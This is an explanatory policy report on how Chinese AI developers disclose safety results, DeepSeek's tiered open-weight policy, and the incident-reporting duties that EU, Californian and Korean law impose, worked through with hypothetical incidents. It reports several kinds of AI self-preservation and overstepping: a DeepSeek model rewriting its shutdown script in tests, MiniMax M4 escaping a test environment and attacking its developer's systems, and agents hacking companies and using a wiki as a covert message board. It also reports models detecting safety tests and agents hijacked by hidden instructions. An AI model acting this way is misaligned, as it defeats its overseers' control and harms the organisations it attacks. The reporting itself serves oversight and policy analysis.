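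China could use the controls more for safety without passing a new law. MOFCOM could ask for test results on the registration form, or make an automatic licence for open weights conditional on an assessment of hacking and biological risks. For now, developers largely decide for themselves how to limit what their models can do in these areas.

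## What do Chinese developers publish about safety without being made to?

Chinese developers publish very little about the safety of individual models, though several became more open in late 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a Reuters report on a count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm. Chinese law lets developers give their pre-launch test results to the regulator without publishing them, so customers abroad depend on what each company chooses to publish.

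### Safety results for 31 of 857 models

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. For each model, it looked for a published safety result that it could match to that specific release.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share of all 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
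| The same, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 models presumably had some safety disclosure but no result that the researchers could tie to them.

The nine results available at launch matter more to a foreign customer than the other 22, because a company decides at launch whether to build on a new model.

The count covers only published results, so it doesn't show how many models the companies tested, how good the tests were, or whether the models passed. The companies may have tested many of the 813 models privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges, and any model behind a public chatbot in China should have gone through the safety assessment for its filing.

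Counting every release equally also makes the share hard to interpret. A developer that publishes one model in 20 sizes and tests only the largest would score 5%, even if nearly all its customers used the tested version. Counting only each company's flagship models could produce a much higher share, or it could show that even the most capable models came without results.

DIGITIMES reported in September 2025 that Chinese companies tend not to publicise risks because it is harder to win over regulators and investors in China with a model that looks risky. If so, the companies with the most worrying results have the strongest reason to keep them private.

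DeepSeek has disclosed more about its training data than Chinese law requires it to tell the public. According to Stanford CRFM, the company has said that it trained the base version of its V3 model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This information doesn't help a customer judge whether the model will assist a hacker.

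### Do foreign developers do better?

The reported SemiAnalysis figures don't cover releases by American or European developers, so 3.6% can't show that Chinese developers do worse than those developers. Large American developers usually publish a safety report with a new flagship model, but they also release small models and variants that would lower their share in a similar count.

The closest thing to a common measure is the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its reviewers assess companies' safety practices as a whole, so a company can do well without publishing a result for every model. No Chinese company made the top three. But the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, and thought that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese firms stronger basic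 accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

That praise means less to customers abroad, whom those rules mostly don't protect.

The reviewers also found that, across companies, disclosures neglected important types of risk and the outside reviewers that companies used were not truly independent. The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents. Such infrastructure does not necessarily involve reporting incidents to anyone outside the company.

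### Promises to test, but not to report

Four voluntary documents set out what Chinese developers say they will do about serious risks:

| Document | What it asks of a company | Incident reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Safety teams, adversarial testing, secure data and infrastructure, more openness | No set recipient or deadline | No enforcement body |
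| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Published risk thresholds, and no deployment if the company can't stay below them | No specific duty | The company explains what role outsiders play |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | "Red lines" and earlier "yellow lines" for dangerous abilities | Up to the company that adopts it | Up to the company that adopts it |
| DeepSeek's systemic risk policy, December 2026 | Extra review before it publishes the weights of its most capable models | None in press accounts | Its own ethics committee |

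China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a trade body, published the December 2024 commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed at first. The text is general, so a signatory could keep its promise to test models without publishing any of the results.

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments alongside companies such as OpenAI and Google. These commitments are more demanding, because a signatory has to say in advance what level of risk it would find intolerable. It also promises to share with "trusted actors", such as its home government, some information that is too sensitive to publish. Zhipu's home government is China's, so if its model were behind Incident B, in which an AI agent breaks into a German company, Zhipu could keep this promise without telling anyone in Germany.

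Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It is a template for developers rather than a pledge. The first version led to tests in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception, and models that copy themselves. In the framework, a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a red line marks a risk that developers should not accept. The template matters more now that DeepSeek, a large developer, has drawn on it. DeepSeek's new policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

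### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic AI risk on 3 December 2026. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) describes the policy as the company's internal framework for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Cyberattacks and loss of control bear directly on what an AI agent might do on someone else's network.

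DeepSeek separately tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Distinguishing ability from tendency is useful because a model may be able to deceive its users yet rarely do so. A low tendency is less reassuring for hacking, because the intention comes from the attacker.

DeepSeek then compares the model with its competitors in each area of risk. The levels are set out by 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*:

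- L1: the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can offer it online and publish the weights once it passes the relevant safety tests.
- L2: the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best models that companies keep behind an API or app. It needs a further analysis of the red lines, strict safeguards and approval.
- L3: the model matches or beats those leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its analysis finds a sufficient safety margin below the red line and it records that margin internally.

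Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 80% on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 95%. A new DeepSeek model would be L1 if it scored 78%, L2 if it scored 88% and L3 if it scored 96%. If a competitor then published the weights of a model that scores 90%, the 88% model would drop to L1, even though its hacking ability had not changed.

A reasonable argument for such a moving scale is that withholding a model does little to stop attackers who can download an equally capable one elsewhere. But if several developers reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The safety tests at L1 are supposed to prevent that, and whether they do depends largely on how strict they are.

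The policy's best feature is that DeepSeek approves open weights separately from online services and, before releasing any model's weights, tests the model without the filters that run on its own servers. This unfiltered version is the right one to test, because it is the one people download. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

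All the checks are internal. An ethics committee of at least seven people from departments such as management, safety, legal and product must approve the release of weights at L2 or above. It can invite outside experts when it thinks that necessary. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek had kept its promises, because the safety margin for an L3 model appears only in the company's own records.

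Liu's account, the most detailed of these, mentions no promise to report incidents to a regulator, a customer or the public. DeepSeek's policy mainly governs what happens before a release. If someone used a DeepSeek model to attack a German company a year after its release, the policy might lead DeepSeek to reconsider its next release, but the company would have no claim to an explanation.

### Removing or withholding dangerous abilities

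Three other developers have recently changed how they release models.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is still 48 points higher than the previous model's 33%.

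This kind of safeguard, unlike a filter, is part of the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets the version with less knowledge of hacking. An attacker can train some of that knowledge back in, but doing so takes data and skill.

Zhipu chose a staged release for GLM-5.3, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* in September. In a staged release, a developer gives access to some users, or through one channel, before opening the model more widely. This gives the developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw or repair the model.

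MiniMax launched M4 through its API on 3 December, but says it will publish the weights only after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks (TrustList's *MiniMax M4*). It has also weakened some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities, and will give a separate Cyber edition only to approved research institutions.

MiniMax was unusually frank about its reasons. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It could also combine several vulnerabilities to escape from a test environment, gain greater control over outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its systems as a result.

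A foreign security team could learn more from that description than from a typical entry in the Chinese filing register. But it describes what the model can do and is not an incident report. Ma doesn't say when the attacks on MiniMax's infrastructure took place, which systems they reached or whether MiniMax told any authority about them.

Chinese law doesn't clearly require the evaluations that MiniMax promised. MiniMax says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters. A model that size would need a licence under the draft export controls, but open weights would get one automatically, with no safety test. MiniMax could shorten the evaluations or drop them, and customers would have little recourse.

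The restrictions may also leave foreign defenders worse off than Chinese ones. Ma says the withheld abilities will go to domestic institutions. The German company in Incident B couldn't use the Cyber edition to search its own network for weaknesses, although a weaker public version might have made the attack harder.

Ma's newspaper, the state-run Global Times, also says that Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly introduced new restrictions, and quotes a Beijing researcher who sees a defining shift towards stricter release conditions. The newspaper has an interest in showing Chinese companies as responsible. Still, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek all made their announcements within six weeks, after the SemiAnalysis count ended. A repeat of the count might find more results, though DeepSeek's policy would not add any by itself because it isn't a test of a particular model.

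### Tests by outsiders

When developers publish so little, outside tests are often the best evidence a foreign customer can get. Tests on downloaded weights show how the model behaves without the developer's filters, while tests through the app or API include those filters, which the developer can change at any time.

Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's safeguards. In late November 2026, it reported that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the safeguards and 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. A customer who saw only the lower figure would badly underestimate how often a downloaded copy without the safeguards might do this, though even 12% is high for a model that is supposed to let people switch it off.

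Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which repeatedly tests leading models and combines measures of their dangerous abilities and the strength of their safeguards into risk indices. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, after Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform, the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. An index can rise when models become more capable and their safeguards stay the same, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that developers have become careless.

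The US government mainly tested downloaded weights. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the models on its own servers. The DeepSeek models complied with malicious requests far more often than American models did. CAISI also tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material they were working on. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

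CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, mainly for capability and censorship. It judged the model the most capable from China at the time but behind the best American ones, and found its Chinese answers heavily censored. Moonshot has since released much stronger models, so this evaluation is dated too.

Outsiders can test a closed American model only through its provider's service, so some of the gap in the DeepSeek comparison may come from American filters rather than safer models. That weakens the claim that DeepSeek trained its models badly, but it matters less to a company choosing between downloaded DeepSeek weights and an American API, because those are the two products it would use. CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American AI abroad, but others can repeat its tests because DeepSeek's weights are public.

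Chinese institutions have also published unflattering results. Shanghai AI Laboratory warned in 2025 that AI systems might copy themselves onto other machines without human oversight, and DIGITIMES reports that the laboratory singled out two DeepSeek models by name. That July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* shows that most of the reported results were anonymous. CAICT works with AIIA to get companies to take part, and may keep results anonymous to secure their cooperation. From the anonymous results, a foreign customer can learn which weaknesses are common but not which models to avoid.

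Even a named and recent result may be too favourable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when they are being evaluated. Public weights let researchers run the same model in many settings and look for changes in its behaviour. This is harder to do through an API that the developer controls.

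The invented Berlin firm uses the Hangzhou developer's API, so it should ask the developer for test results from the hosted service with its current filters, and for notice when those filters change. If the firm later moves the model to its own servers, it will need new tests on the weights alone.

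## What does EU law require of a model served from China?

EU law covers much that Chinese law leaves out, including documentation for business customers, tests for dangerous abilities and reports when an AI agent breaks into someone's network. Most of these duties come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that binds companies directly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its duties, but not the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission has had the power to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026 but has not publicly confirmed using it against a Chinese developer.

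### Which companies the Act covers

The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even one based outside the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the Act's recitals, a provider can do this through an API or a download, whether or not it charges for the model. The invented Hangzhou developer therefore placed its model on the EU market when it sold API access to the Berlin firm.

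The Act also covers AI systems whose output someone uses in the Union. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, that may contain a general-purpose model. If a Californian company uses the developer's API to rank job applicants for an employer in Paris, the company falls under the Act even if it has never sold anything in Europe.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how it interprets the Act but don't bind the courts. Under them, if a company outside the EU builds a model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the model's developer normally counts as the model's provider there. The developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU, as Tencent has done in licences for its Hunyuan models. The company that brings the product to the EU then becomes the model's provider and must produce all the required documentation, even though it didn't train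 the model.

| How the model reaches the EU | Provider of the model | Provider of the finished system | Usual supervisor of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app, on servers in China or elsewhere | The developer | The developer | The Commission's AI Office |
| The developer's API, inside an EU firm's product | The developer | The EU firm | A national authority |
| Another company's servers, running published weights | Usually the developer | Whoever builds the product | Usually a national authority |
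| Weights that an EU firm downloads and builds into a product | Usually the developer | The EU firm | A national authority |

The last column reflects a change in the Omnibus that gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the model. DeepSeek's chatbot therefore has one supervisor, in Brussels. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (张颖, 2026) reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-management software. Siemens would answer to a national authority for that software.

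### When a European firm modifies the model

A European firm that adapts a Chinese model rarely becomes the model's provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. The Hangzhou model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the Berlin firm would have to use about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it. Fine-tuning the model on the firm's customer-service records with 10^22 FLOP would take 0.02% of the original compute. The firm would still be the provider of its own product and have the duties that apply to AI systems.

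This rule is sensible for ordinary fine-tuning, but its threshold is based on how much computing power a modification uses, not how dangerous the result is. Removing the safeguards from an open model takes far less computing power than the threshold, so someone who did this and republished the weights would probably not become the provider of the dangerous version.

It is also unclear whether renaming a model makes a company its provider. The Act's definition, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* reproduces it, covers a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A firm that downloads Qwen and renames it has arguably neither developed the model nor had it developed.

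### What every general-purpose model needs

The provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including website owners' objections to data mining
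- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market, if the provider is based elsewhere.

The second duty entitles the Berlin firm to an explanation of the model it is paying for, which Chinese law does not. The training summary is public. Under the AI Office's template, it lists the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the largest 10% of domains by volume of content. In China, a developer does not have to share that information with anyone but inspectors.

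The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it has to resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the AI Office a contact inside the EU, although the logs and the engineers stay in Hangzhou.

Providers of open models don't owe the first two duties and need no representative. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. DeepSeek's MIT licence meets the licence condition. Providers still owe the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption doesn't apply if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

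Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Extra duties for the most powerful models

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Hangzhou model took 5 × 10^25, five times the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can try to show that the model is an exception.

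Some strong Chinese models fall below the 10^25 FLOP of training compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would cross the threshold at about 46 billion parameters per token. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its abilities and its reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

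Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also protect the models and the infrastructure they run on from attack. These duties differ from China's standard pre-launch test, whose 31 types of risk don't explicitly include cyberattacks or biological weapons.

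Finally, they must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

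Unlike the Chinese definition, this one can cover an attack on someone else's network, but it doesn't mention hacking by name. The Act also sets no deadline in days for these reports.

### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) fills in both details. Independent experts wrote it, and companies can sign it to show how they comply. Its safety chapter sets these deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

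| Type of harm | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and stolen or self-copied weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

A company should report an incident if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. It updates the report at least every four weeks while the incident continues and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines are much longer than China's four hours, but the company may have to reconstruct what an agent did over thousands of requests.

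The Code is voluntary and, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, creates no binding obligations. But the European Commission supervises signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the Code, while other providers have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

No well-known Chinese developer was among the 21 full signatories on the Commission's list in September 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were all missing. Chinese companies weren't alone in staying out. Meta was also missing, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

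DeepSeek may nevertheless be preparing for European questions. The four kinds of risk in its December 2026 policy, from cyberattacks to loss of control, closely match the four the Code singles out, and the policy uses the EU's term "systemic risk". This could be a coincidence, since many safety frameworks use similar categories.

It is harder to find out who has appointed a representative. DeepSeek names the firm Prighter as its representative for data protection, but the AI Act requires a separate mandate. Prighter's founder, Mätzler, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the firm also represents providers of general-purpose models, but doesn't name them, so DeepSeek may or may not be one of them.

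### Chatbots, synthetic content and sexual deepfakes

A different set of duties applies to finished systems, however small the model inside. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. For systems already on the market by 2 August, they had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. A company that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

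Open-source systems are not exempt from these rules. The Hangzhou developer must add the marks for its own app, and the Berlin firm must add them for a product built on the developer's API. A hidden label that the developer adds for the Chinese market might help, but it isn't guaranteed to meet the European requirement.

A separate voluntary code covers labelling. 张颖 reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by early August 2026, but that no Chinese model developer had. Lenovo was the only Chinese company mentioned.

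The Omnibus also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on offering systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A Chinese image model offered in Europe therefore needs safeguards even if its training used far less than 10^25 FLOP. According to the Omnibus's recitals, adequate measures could include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and blocking users who abuse it. Only some of these would still work on a downloaded copy.

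### Incident reports for high-risk systems come later

The AI Act has a second reporting duty, for high-risk systems such as tools that screen job applicants or control access to education. Unlike the Code, the Act sets legally binding deadlines. Providers have 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement.

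The Omnibus has delayed the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It didn't expressly postpone the article on incident reports, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining them aren't yet in force. The better reading is therefore that nobody has to file such a report before December 2027.

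Who receives an incident report will depend on whether the same company built the model and the tool. If the Berlin firm sells a recruitment tool that runs on the Hangzhou API, it will report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. If the Hangzhou developer sells its own recruitment tool, it will report to the AI Office, which will pass the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is based.

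### The 72-hour notice for personal data

The duty most likely to affect a Chinese chatbot company today is the GDPR's breach-notification rule, which predates the AI Act. The company that decides how and why to use personal data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to individuals is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. There is no minimum number of victims, and late notice can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

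A company with an EU headquarters can usually deal with one lead data protection authority. A Chinese company without an EU headquarters can't do this just by appointing a representative. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, it has to report a personal data breach to the authority in every member state where affected people live.

A company that only processes data for a customer has the simpler duty of telling the customer about a breach without undue delay. The customer then has 72 hours from when it learns of the breach to report it.

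The Commission has proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notice only when the risk is high. The proposal is part of a separate omnibus that was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), so companies should plan for the 72-hour deadline.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission can demand information from a model provider, test the model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine providers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

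The European Commission has unusually far-reaching powers to test models. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can request the weights, the source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also have the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do. For a service from China, this could mean that European officials or their experts work on servers in Hangzhou unobserved by the developer, which the Chinese authorities would probably resist.

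Before fining a provider, the Commission sends its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply in an EU language. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it has initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

For systems under the AI Office's sole supervision, such as a developer's own chatbot, the Omnibus adds daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data, which could prevent the loss of a chatbot's logs after an incident. Its inspectors can search and seal offices only in the Union, so this power is of little use against a company whose only European presence is a representative.

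With open weights, the Commission can order a developer to stop distributing a model, but the order won't affect copies already downloaded.

Staffing may limit enforcement as much as the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### The first uses of these powers

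The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and a company that ignores both risks a fine.

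The Commission hasn't named the recipients. Cornelißen reports that the Commission told journalists the requests went mainly to companies it wasn't already in informal contact with. That description could easily fit Chinese developers, but it doesn't prove that any of them received a request.

The first known investigation concerns American companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such attacks. The outcome will also matter to Chinese developers because it should clarify a provider's duties when its model attacks someone else's systems.

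### Both incidents under EU law

Suppose again that the Hangzhou developer learns of each incident at 9 a.m. on a Monday. For Incident A, assume that some of the 50,000 EU users registered for the developer's own app and the rest used the Berlin firm's product.

| Incident | Who acts | What it has to do | Deadline | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leak of chat records | The developer | Notify the data protection authorities about its own app's users | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Binding |
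| A | The developer | Tell the Berlin firm about that firm's users | Without undue delay | Binding |
| A | The Berlin firm | Notify its data protection authority | 72 hours after it learns of the leak | Binding |
| A | The developer | Report to the AI Office, if the leak is a serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday | Voluntary Code |
| B: break-in by an AI agent | The developer | Report to the AI Office, if the break-in is a serious incident | Without undue delay | Binding |
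| B | The developer | Send the first report under the Code | Saturday, or Wednesday for critical infrastructure | Voluntary Code |
| B | The German company | Notify its data protection authority, if personal data leaked | 72 hours after it learns of the leak | Binding |

In Incident A, one affected person can be enough to trigger a duty to notify under EU law, so the question in Chinese law of whether foreign users count as "citizens" does not arise. Leaked chats often contain health problems, work secrets and family disputes, so the developer and the Berlin firm would probably have to inform their users as well as the authorities. If the developer's users live in 12 member states, it has to contact authorities in all 12 by Thursday morning. It is less clear that the AI Office should get a report, because a database left open beside the model is a security failure but may not be an incident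 of the AI system itself.

EU law differs most from Chinese law on Incident B. A break-in that seriously damaged the German company should count under the Act, whose definition includes incidents as well as malfunctions and covers indirect harm. The developer could therefore still have to report it even if it argued that its model didn't malfunction because the agent did what the attacker wanted. OpenAI set a loose precedent by filing an incident report with the Commission after its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, which sounds less serious than breaking into a company. Cornelißen notes that the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, even though OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. It is therefore still unclear how long a delay is "undue", especially for a company that hasn't signed the Code.

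The duty in Incident B also depends on how much compute the model took to train. In the South Korean attacks, the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. If a model like that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train and the Commission hadn't designated it, the developer would not have to tell the AI Office about the same attack on a German bank. The German authorities would have to rely on the victim's report and ask the developer for its logs, which Chinese law may not let it hand over.

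## What do American and Korean laws require of a model served from China?

American state laws require less of a Chinese developer than EU law does, mainly because they apply to fewer models. California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. South Korea's law applies to more foreign companies, but its fines are small and the government has generally deferred them for at least a year.

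### What developers must publish in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) count towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release.

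Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. If a developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the developer is a "large" frontier developer and has more duties.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially change an old one. A smaller developer's report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. SemiAnalysis looked for similar disclosures for 857 Chinese models and found them at launch for only nine.

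Large developers must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework explains how the company identifies dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, but the state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework. If DeepSeek came under the law and used its December 2026 policy as its framework, California could enforce the company's promise to review its most capable models before publishing their weights.

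Companies may leave out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Chinese law is not on that list, so a developer couldn't justify an omission just by citing a Chinese government order.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It counts a model as deployed when the developer lets others use, modify or copy it, which includes publishing the weights. But a Californian firm that downloads and adapts a Chinese model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more computing power itself than the law's threshold. If the original model is also below the threshold, neither the firm nor the Chinese developer has duties under the law.

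An older Californian law is more likely than SB 53 to apply to an ordinary Chinese chatbot. It requires developers that make a generative AI system publicly available to Californians to post documentation about its training data on their websites, according to the legislature's summary of SB 53. The summary gives no compute threshold for this requirement. The hypothetical Hangzhou developer may therefore have to describe its training data in California, much as it does in the EU, even if SB 53 doesn't apply.

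### Which incidents count in California

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

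A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports. The law doesn't require members of the public to live in California, so a German victim could use the portal, but the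 office doesn't have to review reports from the public.

The reports are confidential. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year. It can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments.

The definition is too narrow to cover Incident B, in which an AI agent breaks into a German company. On the natural reading, the break-in would have to injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a fall in the company's share price wouldn't count. Even then, the developer could argue that a human attacker was supervising the agent. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software, such as the break-in tool in the South Korean bank attacks, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

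This gap has already appeared in California, where SB 53 didn't apply to a hack involving OpenAI, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced both bills, calls the veto a mistake. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concludes in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

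Incident A, the leak of chat records, isn't a critical safety incident either, because it didn't involve the model's weights. California's separate data breach law may still require notice to state residents.

### A developer with no office in California

SB 53 doesn't specify whether it applies to companies based outside California. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, and it doesn't require an office, a server or a minimum number of customers in the state. It also requires courts to interpret it liberally.

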